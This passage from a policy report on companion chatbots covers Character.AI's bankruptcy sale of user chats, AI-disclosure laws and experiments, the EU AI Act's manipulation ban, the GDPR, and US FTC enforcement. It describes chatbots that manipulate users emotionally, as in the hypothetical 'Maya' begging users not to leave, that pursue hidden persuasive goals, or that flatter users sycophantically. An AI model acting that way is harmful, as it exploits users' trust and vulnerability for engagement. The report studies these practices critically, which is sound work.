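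On October 27 the US Trustee asked for an ombudsman, particularly to review minors' data, health data and anything else "users would reasonably expect to be private". The states joined the request two days later, adding that the company's paperwork did not make it "readily apparent" that it wanted to sell its entire platform (Rijo, 2026, *39 states and DC say Character.ai user data needs a privacy ombudsman*).

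The company replied that the law did not require an ombudsman because its policy allowed the transfer. It also argued that it could not afford a much longer process. However, it was willing to accept an ombudsman in some circumstances and was negotiating with the US Trustee.

At a hearing on October 30, Judge Brendan Shannon "strongly encourage[d]" the company to consider an appointment but did not order one, according to anoni.net, which quotes a summary by the legal news service MLex. He also indicated that he would overrule the objections to the proposed sale rules, and approved the rules on November 4.

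By November 18, the court had ordered the appointment of an ombudsman, as Alaska Native News' *Acting Attorney General Cori Mills Helps Secure Privacy Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports. The US Trustee had also named Lucy L. Thomson to the role, according to a list of court documents in Jones's *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (2026). A likely reason for the appointment is that the company had just chosen a bidder for the app and its user data. In October, the only named bidder had been Disney, which did not want the app or the data.

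North Carolina's attorney general says the ombudsman must report on privacy problems and propose protections before any sale, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

The 2025 bankruptcy sale of the DNA testing company 23andMe also had a privacy ombudsman. In both cases, the records contain information about people who were never customers. A DNA test can reveal something about the customer's relatives, and a chat may describe a sister's divorce or a child's illness. But a DNA company can list fairly precisely what it holds on each customer, whereas a chat history can contain almost anything. A court can order a companion operator to leave sensitive conversations out of the sale, but a person or software would have to search the chats to find them.

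### The contract of November 16

On November 14, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed one day earlier, as the opening bidder for everything outside Disney's license. The LLC offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take over some of Character.AI's liabilities, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026).

Character.AI asked the court to let it keep the bidder's financial backer secret, because disclosure could expose the backer's investment strategy. Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the judge approved the bidder on November 24 on condition that the company reveal the backer. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

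The two companies had signed a 60-page contract on November 16. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, explains that it requires a court order with three effects:

- Chats and account data can move to the buyer "without requiring any further consent of any third parties".
- The buyer has no liability for "any user interactions" with Character.AI before the sale closes.
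- The buyer has no obligations that it has not agreed to.

In the contract, Character.AI also makes statements about users' consent, its age checks, minors and its dealings with the attorneys general. These statements were not in the November 5 template, but they add less protection than they seem to, because Character.AI makes them to the buyer, not to its users, and they expire when the sale closes. If the buyer learned a month later that users had never agreed to some use of their chats, it could probably no longer hold Character.AI to those statements. The contract does not commit the buyer to any privacy or safety rules after closing.

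If Maya's operator went bankrupt and sold its business on the same terms, the buyer would get the user's message about night shifts, sertraline and the quarrel with Anna without having to ask. If Maya had given the user dangerous advice about the medication a year earlier, the user could claim compensation only from the bankrupt seller, which might have little money left. The buyer's protection covers interactions before the sale, so it would not obviously excuse misusing the message afterwards.

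Some of these terms are reasonable. Few investors would take over a business that had faced several lawsuits over suicides if they were liable for conversations they had no part in. Asking the holders of more than 21 million accounts for consent would also take time, and many who had stopped using the app would never reply.

The company could instead ask users for consent when they next log in and exclude the records of anyone who doesn't reply from the sale. The privacy analyst Sydney Saubestre told Smalley that customers should at least have to opt into the sale of their data. An opt-in would protect people who forgot about the app years ago, and the buyer would lose little if it wants active users.

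Saubestre's view that the old privacy policy would bind the buyer looks less certain now that the company has filed this contract. Hong and Constantin both report that the contract does not require the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections.

### The states' objection

On November 20 the attorneys general objected to the sale to Smirks and Pangs. According to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, the coalition had by then grown to 41 states and Washington, D.C., including Florida, Maryland and Missouri, which had not signed the October notice.

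The attorneys general argued that state law prohibits the company from selling users' personal information, particularly chats that people wrote as minors or that contain sensitive data. They also argued that nobody can transfer the platform without the safeguards that state laws on consumer protection and companion chatbots require. If the judge agreed, it would matter little whether the privacy policy allowed a transfer, because a policy cannot permit something the law forbids.

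The attorneys general objected both to the transfer and to what the buyer could do with the data. *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026), written for Oregon's justice department, explains that the buyer could use the data as it liked or resell it, and would not have to honor requests to delete it. Along with the chats, the buyer would get the risk scores that Character.AI had assigned to users it flagged.

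The states asked the judge to exclude sensitive data and the models trained on it from the sale, citing cases in which regulators had made companies delete such models. This goes further than excluding the chats, because a buyer who received no chats from children could still benefit from a model trained on them. Kentucky has alleged in a lawsuit that Character.AI used minors' personal disclosures to improve its model and concealed this, though no court has established that it did.

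According to Jones's account of the states' filings, the company told the buyer that it kept records of where each model's training data came from and which consents and policies applied. Jones wants the court to pause the sale until someone has thoroughly reviewed those records.

### The auction and the company's reply

The auction took place as planned at the start of December. Smirks and Pangs won the app with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, and Disney won its license at its opening price. Immersive Holdings LLC became the backup bidder for the app.

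In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company denied that this was "a sale of user data to a data buyer". It said Smirks and Pangs would keep the service running and users would keep their histories. It also said that under-18s' accounts and the associated data would not transfer.

The claim that the buyer will run the service is plausible. The News International reports that the package includes 58 contracts for servers and AI infrastructure, which would be of little use to a buyer who wanted only the data. Many users would probably also choose a transfer that kept their chat history.

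But a buyer can exploit the records while running the service. According to Rijo, the Consumer Federation of America warned the judge that advertising technology firms and data brokers could exploit the chats. No evidence has emerged that Smirks and Pangs plans to sell the chats. The company says the buyer is committed to high standards of safety and privacy, but the contract of November 16 contains no such commitment. Users would be safer if the judge wrote that commitment into the order.

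The exclusion of under-18 accounts is more specific and addresses part of the states' objection. In November, the attorneys general treated the chats from 2.1 million accounts registered to minors as part of the sale. The company may have made a concession since then, or the states may have read the same terms differently. Under the sale rules, the states can still object at the hearing to changes in the contract.

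Even if the company carries out the exclusion fully, some children's chats could still reach the buyer. The figure of 2.1 million depends on the ages people gave, and the states believe that the company has recorded some children as adults. An exclusion based on current age would also miss users who have grown up since they wrote their messages, such as someone who confided in a character at 16 in 2023 and would be an adult by the time of the sale. The states' objection applies to all chats that people wrote as minors, including these.

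The company also did not say in its announcement what will happen to the data that does not transfer. Deleting it would end most of the risk, except for the risk from what the models have already learned. If the data stays with what remains of the bankrupt company, someone still has to pay to keep it secure.

### Why the price does not reveal what the chats are worth

The bid covers the whole business, including its brand, app and models, and the buyer also takes on its losses. The price could therefore be lower than the value of the chats alone if the buyer expects to spend a lot before the business makes money.

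The table shows how two buyers could arrive at the same cash bid for very different reasons. All the amounts except the total are invented.

| What the buyer is valuing | Buyer who wants the service | Buyer who wants the data |
|---|---|---|
| Brand, app and models | $35.0 million | $10.0 million |
| Expected losses after the sale | −$15.0 million | −$15.0 million |
| Chat histories | $4.7 million | $29.7 million |
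| Cash bid | $24.7 million | $24.7 million |

Even this overstates how separate the parts are, because the app is worth more with the chat histories, and the histories are worth more to a buyer who can keep the users talking.

The auction is another reason not to read much into the price. The cash offer rose from $10 million to $24.7 million in about two weeks, although the chats were the same, or fewer if the company had removed the under-18 accounts by then. The bid rose because of competition or because the opening offer was low. The $32 million total is even harder to interpret because more than $7 million of it is not cash.

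A sale of records alone would be more informative. Smalley mentions that Google offered the bankrupt Spirit Airlines $10 million for employees' personal data, which it wanted for training models. The offer shows that a large company will pay millions for such records without buying the business that collected them, but an airline's staff data is too different from companion chats to show what the chats would sell for.

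### The decision before the court

As of December 5, 2026, the sale still needed the court's approval. Judge Shannon had scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8, and the company expected to complete both deals around December 31.

The judge could approve the sale as proposed, block the transfer of some or all of the data, or add conditions such as following the old privacy policy and honoring deletion requests. The contract rules out obligations that the buyer has not accepted, so Smirks and Pangs would probably have to agree to any new conditions and could otherwise refuse to complete the purchase. If that happened, Immersive Holdings would be entitled to buy the app, so the judge has some room to insist on protections without forcing the service to close.

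## Whether disclosure protects users

Lawmakers who want to protect users of companion chatbots have mostly started by requiring notices, especially a notice that the user is talking to an AI. Notices are cheap, and they don't restrict how companies design their products or whether adults use them. But a notice changes what people do only if it gives them new information that they can act on.

### Four things an operator could disclose

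Telling users that a character is an AI would expose any pretence of being human, such as a claim to be a licensed therapist. It would reveal little else, since users still wouldn't know who pays for the character's advice or who reads their chats.

A chatbot could also label replies that a third party has paid for. Such a label would show that a recommendation for a DriftWell mattress was sponsored. But it has to be attached to a particular sentence or product, and Qiu and Mei argue that disclosure becomes harder as sponsors move from naming products to shaping preferences.

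The operator could also explain what happens to the conversation, including who can read it, whether it is used to train a model and who would get it in a sale. Privacy policies cover some of this, but people usually accept them before they have confided anything. Showing the same facts on the chat screen would contradict a character that promises to keep a secret.

The operator could disclose what it trains or instructs the chatbot to do. Chai has written on its website that it trains models to increase screen time, but someone using the app may never see that page. This kind of disclosure would reveal a reward model that favors replies that keep people talking, but not necessarily the tactics the chatbot learns, since training can produce manipulative replies that the developers never asked for and don't know about.

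### The notices that the law requires

The three main laws now in force all require operators to disclose that the chatbot is an AI, though they differ in who must be told and how often.

| Law | In force since | Who must get the notice | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | November 5, 2025 | Every user | At the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours while it continues |
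| California's SB 243 | January 1, 2026 | Any user, if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human | No set time |
| California's SB 243 | January 1, 2026 | Users the operator knows are minors | At least every three hours while an interaction continues, with a reminder to take a break |
| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | August 2, 2026 | People who interact directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious that it is one | By the first interaction, with no repeats |

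The New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) gives adults the most protection. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

Adults in California may have no right to a notice that they are talking to an AI. The law requires one only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human, and someone who downloads an app that advertises AI companions would hardly be misled. The law firm Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) points out that the law doesn't explain how to apply the "reasonable person" test, and suggests that companies give the notice anyway because users can sue. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a user injured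 by a violation can claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The final law omits requirements that made an earlier version of the bill much stronger. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, that version would have required a notice to every user at the start of an interaction and every three hours after that. Operators would also have had to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more.

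With a three-hour interval, many users will never see the reminder repeated. The average Character.AI user spends two hours a day on the service, and wouldn't reach the first reminder even if those two hours were one sitting. Neither state defines a continuing interaction, so it isn't clear whether a ten-minute break restarts the three hours.

By September 2026, twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws with some duty to disclose that the chatbot is an AI, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Washington will require hourly reminders for minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*, and operators there will have to stop chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to users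 of any age.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on September 10, 2026. The law will limit how long minors can use chatbots and require operators to alert parents to a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The law also amends the section of SB 243 that contains the notice duties. The three-hour reminder in the table may change, because a late-August draft removed the rules for minors from that section and added a separate chapter on children's safety (California Legislature, *SB 1119*).

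A second New York law, in force from January 1, 2027, bars operators from offering minors chatbots that pretend to be human or have other unsafe features, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. These newer laws rely more on restrictions than on notices, at least for children. For adults, the AI notice is still the main protection companion laws offer against being misled.

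### Experiments on telling people that they are talking to AI

Shortly before Article 50 took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested the kind of notice it requires. They had 1,500 UK adults each discuss one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. One group saw no notice, while another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout it.

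Support rose by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 points with it. The study was large enough to rule out the label having an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the people who saw the label, 98% remembered it afterwards. But at least 98% of people in every group knew they had been talking to an AI, including those who had seen no label. Nearly 30% of the unlabeled group mistakenly remembered seeing one.

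One objection to disclosure notices is that users already know they are talking to a machine, so the notice does not address the harm. Companion users do seem to know this. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions, found that people attached emotional significance to their chats "despite knowing they are artificial".

Even when an AI label tells people something new, it may not make them harder to persuade. In July 2024, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed each of 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favor of one of four policies (*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, 2025). They told some participants that an expert AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about who wrote it. Of those given no label, 39% thought a person had written the message and 31% thought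 an AI had.

Almost everyone who saw the AI label believed it, but the label did not significantly affect how far they changed their minds. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points across the experiment. Older participants responded somewhat less to the message when it carried an AI label rather than a human one.

The messages tested by Gallegos and colleagues relied on evidence and expert opinion, which people can weigh without caring who wrote them. Gallegos and colleagues expect an AI label to matter more for personal, human-sounding appeals. A companion chatbot's "I get so lonely" is such an appeal, since it depends on there being someone who feels lonely. But companion users have usually known from the start that they are talking to a chatbot, and the pleas in De Freitas's experiments still kept some people talking.

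Other studies have found that labels do have an effect. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them. In another, people were more willing to act on legal advice from an AI than from a lawyer, but only when they didn't know which was which. The first study measured people's opinion of an argument, which can differ from its effect on them. The second suggests that a label can matter when someone is choosing between a machine and a professional. A label might therefore help a user who mistakes a therapist character for a real therapist more than it would help someone chatting with Maya about a bad day.

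### Experiments on disclosing more

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the AI label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method, and an order to hide its goal. Support in this group rose by only 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups.

People who saw the instructions argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they didn't get noticeably angrier. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A company therefore has good reason not to disclose its instructions unless the law requires it.

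The notice revealed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered. It also used a single short conversation about politics. The researchers warn that people may get used to such a notice, which is a serious concern with a companion chatbot that someone opens every day.

A test closer to companionship had a less encouraging result. For Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that had instructions to take their side. Participants saw either no banner or one of three:

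- "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- A warning that the chatbot may agree with and validate users even when they are wrong.
- The same warning, with a statement that this has been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The AI notice had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The two warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less and see it as slightly less objective, but didn't reliably change how strongly people believed they were in the right or how willing they were to apologize or make amends. People felt just as understood and cared for as those who saw no banner.

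If Maya told a user that the quarrel was all Anna's fault, such a warning might make the user doubt Maya's judgment a little without making them any more likely to ring Anna. Because every participant talked to the flattering chatbot, the experiment didn't measure how much the flattery influenced them, and so how much influence a warning could have removed. It relied on earlier studies to establish that this kind of flattery influences people.

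Labels on advertising have produced a similar result. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 55.5% of people chose a promoted book when shown a warning and "Sponsored" labels, compared with 61.2% without them. That difference could be due to chance, though the experiment doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

The labels helped people notice the promotion. Accuracy at identifying the promoted books rose from 17.9% to 35.1%, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero. This is still low for labeled books. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the labels but didn't connect them with the chatbot's advice.

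It is unclear why disclosing the chatbot's aim worked so much better in the political experiment. The notice may have been more effective because it described what this chatbot would do in this conversation, whereas the warning about flattery described only what it "may" do. But the book warning was specific too. The stakes may also matter, since people had little to lose by taking a sponsored book. None of these experiments tested telling people that the company trains the character to keep them talking, which is the disclosure that would matter most on a companion app.

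### Whether reminders can hurt isolated users

In a February 2026 opinion paper, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that repeated AI notices could do harm, because someone who already feels alone may feel worse when reminded that their one source of support isn't human. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes the argument.

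Some researchers think that reminding users a chatbot isn't human could strengthen their attachment to it. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them. Confiding tends to make people feel closer, so a reminder that nobody is listening might encourage them to confide more and deepen the attachment. The researchers warn that in the most extreme cases, reminders could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

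This argument draws on related research, and nobody seems to have tested it by sending reminders to attached users over weeks or months. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want research on when to send reminders and when to pause them, and they expect less harm in conversations that are not emotionally intense.

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of Character.AI users, found that people who confided more in companion chatbots tended to have lower well-being. It raises similar concerns but recommends telling users explicitly that the chatbot isn't a person, has no feelings and can't replace human care. Its data can't settle the dispute either, since unhappy people may confide more.

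A fixed three-hour timer is a poor compromise between these views. It could interrupt someone while they describe a bereavement, yet never reach a person who chats for two hours every night. A notice at the start of the day, as New York requires, seems less likely to hurt anyone.

### Disclosure as a promise that regulators can enforce

A notice can be useful even if it doesn't change users' behavior, because it puts the company on record. Manipulation is hard to prove from outside, especially when only the company can see the system prompt. But if Maya's operator has told users that nobody pays for Maya's suggestions, a regulator can show that the statement was false just by finding DriftWell's payments.

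In Character.AI's bankruptcy, state attorneys general cited the company's promise not to sell personal information, although its policy had weakened that promise by allowing transfers in a sale.

This defense of disclosure is weakest for the notice that the law requires. The statement "Maya is an AI" remains true whatever the operator does with the user's data or attention. Regulators can punish a missing notice. In Washington, a violation will count as an "unfair or deceptive act" for which users can sue, according to Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*. But a company that displays the notice has promised almost nothing, and statements about payment, data and training would give regulators much more to enforce.

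Disclosures of purpose would have to be specific, because a company can hardly break a promise that it "may use data to improve services". They would also have to be checkable, because they depend on what the company chooses to report. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want them to be binding and open to audit.

Companies may use notices as an excuse, arguing that users knew the risks. California's SB 243 limits this because giving the notice does not release an operator from its duties under other laws.

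### A notice for Maya's users

Suppose that Maya's operator trains for engagement, sells sponsored recommendations and uses chats for training. An honest notice could be quite short:

> Maya is an AI character that our company runs. We train Maya to keep you chatting and to bring you back to the app. DriftWell pays us when you click on its mattresses. We mark those suggestions "Paid". We keep your chats until you delete them. Our staff can read them, we train our models on them, and a company that buys us will get them.

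The operator could show this notice at sign-up and whenever it changes, and keep it one tap away from the chat. The "Paid" label would have to appear beside each suggestion, because few people will remember DriftWell's name from an earlier notice. An operator that took no money from sponsors could replace the third part with "Nobody pays for Maya's suggestions," which many users would welcome.

New York's companion law, California's SB 243 and the AI notice rule in Article 50 require only the disclosure in the first sentence, and an adult in California might not be entitled even to that. Privacy laws make many companies explain how they use data, but the explanation is usually in a long policy. General consumer law can treat a hidden payment as deceptive.

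No law described here makes an operator tell users what it trains a companion to do. The closest model that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found is the EU's regulation on political advertising, which doesn't apply to chatbots. It requires political ads to state who sponsored them and, if they were targeted using personal data, the main reasons a person is seeing them.

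## Laws that limit manipulation and the use of conversations

A company can display an honest notice without changing its conduct, so a regulator needs a rule against the conduct itself to stop it. The European Union bans some kinds of manipulative AI and limits what companies may do with personal data. The United States relies on older consumer law and a growing number of state laws. Regulators have used these rules against companion chatbot operators only a few times, and courts have rarely decided how they apply.

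### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits harmful manipulation by AI. The unofficial guide *EU AI Act prohibited practices* lists it first among ten prohibited practices, including two added by an amendment on December 2, 2026. A company that violates Article 5 risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which do not bind the courts, divide the ban into four conditions. A regulator has to establish all of them:

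1. A company puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behavior materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people do something they would not otherwise have done.
4. This behavior causes someone significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

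There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the behavior and the harm.

### The ban applied to one farewell

Suppose a user in Milan tells Maya they are going to bed, and Maya replies, "Please don't go. I get so lonely when you leave me." The operator offers the app in the EU, which meets the first condition.

A regulator could probably establish the second condition too. The Commission says manipulative techniques typically exploit biases, psychological vulnerabilities or a person's situation, and this reply exploits guilt. The reply is arguably also deceptive, because Maya does not sit alone waiting. The ban covers systems that learned manipulation from their training data or from human feedback, so it could apply even if nobody told Maya to beg. Incidental manipulation is exempt if the company has taken suitable precautions, but an operator that had tested its farewells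 and ignored the results could hardly rely on that exception. Telling users that Maya is an AI would not be a complete defense, since the Commission accepts that a deceptive technique can still work on people who have seen a notice.

The third condition is harder to meet, because a minor influence is not enough. In De Freitas's experiment, a plea delayed people by only 26 seconds on average. A regulator would have a better case if one user regularly stayed up for hours after such pleas. The Commission normally considers the effect on an average person, but it lets regulators consider a particular individual when the manipulation is personalized.

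Significant harm is the hardest to prove. Losing half a minute of sleep is trivial, but brief effects may count if they happen often, because the Commission looks at how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and how the effects add up. One of its examples closely resembles a companion chatbot. In it, an app uses human-like features and emotional cues to make people dependent on it, potentially leading to suicidal behavior. But that example concerns a whole design with a grave outcome, and there is little evidence of significant harm to ordinary users. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm chatbots made goodbyes sadder but did not measurably affect general well-being.

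A regulator would also have to link the harm to the farewells, which could be difficult because many heavy users may have been lonely or ill before they installed the app. The Commission excludes harm from outside causes that the company could not reasonably have foreseen, but a company's own research could defeat that defense. Claypool cites a Harvard case study in which Replika's internal research found that its heavy users tended to be struggling with problems such as bipolar disorder, trauma or the loss of a job. A company that knows this can foresee that some users will react badly to a plea to stay.

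A regulator would therefore almost certainly lose a case about one farewell. It might win a case about months of pleas to a dependent user, but it would need the chat logs and the company's test results.

An article in the think tank Future of Privacy Forum's series *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* finds the threshold for the bans high and some of the conditions highly subjective. Companies can also object to the subjectivity, because the Commission accepts that they may pursue engagement in ways that respect users' autonomy but gives no measure of when engagement becomes manipulation. The Commission also wants regulators to read the bans narrowly because the fines are so large. Regulators have been able to enforce the bans since August 2025, but about six months later none had announced any action, according to another article in the series.

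### Vulnerable users and EU consumer law

Article 5 also bans AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The regulator doesn't have to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision, but it still has to show material distortion of behaviour and significant harm. Loneliness is not on the list, because anyone can be lonely, but heavy debt can count as a specific economic situation. If Maya steered a user who was deep in debt to a payday lender, that might break this ban more clearly than a sad goodbye would.

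The ban is also easier to apply when the user is a child. The European Commission gives the example of a system that simulates emotions, fosters unhealthy attachment in children and manipulates how long they use it. The Commission adds that a risk adults might accept is often unacceptable for children.

Under the EU's older Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a regulator does not have to prove significant harm, only that a misleading or aggressive practice is likely to make an average consumer take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise take. The Commission's guidance includes continuing to use a service among these decisions. The directive is therefore a more promising tool than the AI Act against manipulative farewells. Maya's nonexistent voice recording would be an even clearer case because it led to a payment page.

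The Commission also plans a Digital Fairness Act to address deceptive and addictive design and personalized practices that exploit people's vulnerabilities. It could ban particular tactics by name, which would spare regulators much of the argument over what counts as manipulation. Technology trade groups argue that the EU should enforce the rules it has before adding more. The existing directive is broad enough to lend that argument some support, but hardly anyone has tested it on companion chatbots.

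### What EU data protection law requires

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. There are six, including consent, a contract with the user and the company's "legitimate interest", which it must weigh against the user's rights. The company must also collect data for specified purposes and not later use it in ways incompatible with them. It may use sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or sex life, only under certain exceptions, of which explicit consent is the most relevant to companion chatbots. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this restriction also covers data that reveals such facts indirectly.

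The operator can probably rely on its contract to process the earlier message, in which Maya's user mentions night shifts, the care-home fees and sertraline, in order to answer it. It needs a separate legal basis to train a model on the message, and targeting mattress advertisements would be another purpose. The mention of sertraline is health data, so a legitimate interest would not be enough for that part.

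### Italy's fine against Replika's owner

The best-documented use of these rules against a companion operator is Italy's case against Luka, the US company that runs Replika. On February 2, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and Luka blocked access to the app there. In June the authority suspended the order on conditions that included a new privacy policy and age checks. It later fined Luka €5 million, according to its May 2025 press release *AI*.

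The full decision, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), judges Replika as it was on the day of the block. It contains three main findings:

- **Legal basis.** Luka's privacy policy mentioned consent, the service users had requested and other legal authorization, but did not connect any of these to a particular use of data. It gave no basis at all for developing the language model.
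- **Transparency.** The policy was only in English and did not say how long Luka kept data. It did not distinguish between using chats to answer people and using them to improve the model.
- **Age checks.** Luka said that Replika was for adults, but it asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender. It did not block people who told the chatbot they were under 18.

By 2025 Luka had corrected the first problem but only part of the others. Users who had signed up with a false birth date could later enter their real one and keep their access. Someone who failed the age check could get around the 24-hour waiting period by using a private browser window and another email address. The authority gave Luka 30 days to fix the age checks and the remaining faults in its policy.

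Luka did not respond to the formal charges, but it had explained its practices in letters in 2023. It said it improved its model with users' reactions, ratings and short pieces of conversation, after removing names and shuffling the pieces. It claimed a legitimate interest in doing so, and said it did not use conversations for advertising. It also told the authority that charging for romantic content would provide a further age check, because users would need a payment card. This safety measure also brought in money, because Replika sells intimacy through the same paywall.

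Despite the large fine, the decision resolves only a narrow question about intimate data. The authority penalized Luka for not identifying its legal bases for processing data in time, but did not decide whether the ones Luka later claimed are valid. It started a separate investigation into those bases and how Luka trains its model and anonymizes data.

The authority did not rule on sensitive data either. It had raised the issue in its 2023 emergency order but left it out of the charges a year later. Luka had argued that users give explicit consent by sharing such details spontaneously. This seems doubtful, particularly for training, since a person who mentions an antidepressant to Maya is asking for a reply. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, writes that the authority cited an insufficient legal basis for processing emotional data when it issued the fine,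 but the decision contains no such finding.

### The appeal and the OpenAI ruling

Luka has appealed, and the case was still pending in May 2026. A ruling in favor of OpenAI shows one way Luka could win. In March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled a larger fine from the same authority, €15 million over ChatGPT. The court held that Italy had no authority to judge OpenAI and did not find the company innocent, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026).

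Under the GDPR, a company with a base in an EU country deals mainly with that country's regulator. OpenAI had no EU base when Italy began investigating it, but later set one up in Ireland. Luka told the Italian authority that it had a base in the Netherlands. The authority rejected this claim because Luka gave no name or address for the base, and Replika's terms described a Delaware company operating in San Francisco.

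The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) concludes that no fine of this kind has survived, but it counts only the OpenAI fine as final. The Replika fine is not final, and no court is known to have overturned it.

### Unfair and deceptive practices in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, relies mainly on a 1914 law whose Section 5 now forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices".

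A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A therapist character's promise that a chat is confidential fits this test well, because people may confide more if they believe it. Maya's claim to be lonely fits less well, because the operator could argue that no reasonable adult takes it literally.

A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Proving substantial injury is the main obstacle, as in the EU. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, emotional harm is not ordinarily enough. A regulator would have a stronger case if it could show that a character's pleas led people to spend money or damaged their health.

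The FTC has had more success with designs that cost people money. In 2022 Epic Games agreed to pay $245 million over claims that it had tricked players into unwanted purchases. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion over claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel. A separate federal law on online subscriptions requires clear terms, informed consent and a simple way to cancel. The FTC could apply these rules to a companion app's payment screens without deciding what counts as emotional manipulation.

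The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 alone. It typically negotiates a 20-year order and seeks penalties if the company breaks it.

### The FTC's inquiry and complaints against companion apps

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about companion chatbots. It asked how they make money from engagement, develop characters, test for harm, particularly to children, and use or share what people say in conversations. The answers could include internal tests and instructions that outside researchers never see. But the FTC did not send the order to the operators of Replika, Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz, so it may learn less about some of the apps that depend most on companionship.

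Such an inquiry is a study and does not accuse anyone of breaking the law, although the FTC can use what it learns to start an investigation. It can also take years. A similar study of social media and video companies began in December 2020 and led to a report in September 2024.

Advocacy groups have asked the FTC to act against particular companies. Mills reports that three organizations filed a complaint in January 2025 alleging that Luka marketed Replika deceptively, used fake testimonials, and exploited vulnerable users through its design and sales tactics. The Consumer Federation of America filed its complaint about therapist characters that June. Anyone can file a complaint with the FTC, and the agency does not have to act on it.

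FTC commissioners have also disagreed about how far the agency's powers reach. In January 2025, the FTC referred a complaint about Snap's My AI chatbot to the Justice Department, which can take such cases to court. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, objected that the case would conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. He became chairman days later and was leading the agency when it began its inquiry into the seven companies.

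### State suits and the free speech defense

States have their own laws against unfair and deceptive practices, and many allow fines for a first violation. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026 under its consumer protection and privacy laws. Mills reports that Texas opened an investigation that March into allegedly deceptive mental health services aimed at children. A state can normally pursue such a case against a bankrupt company, but it can have trouble collecting a fine.

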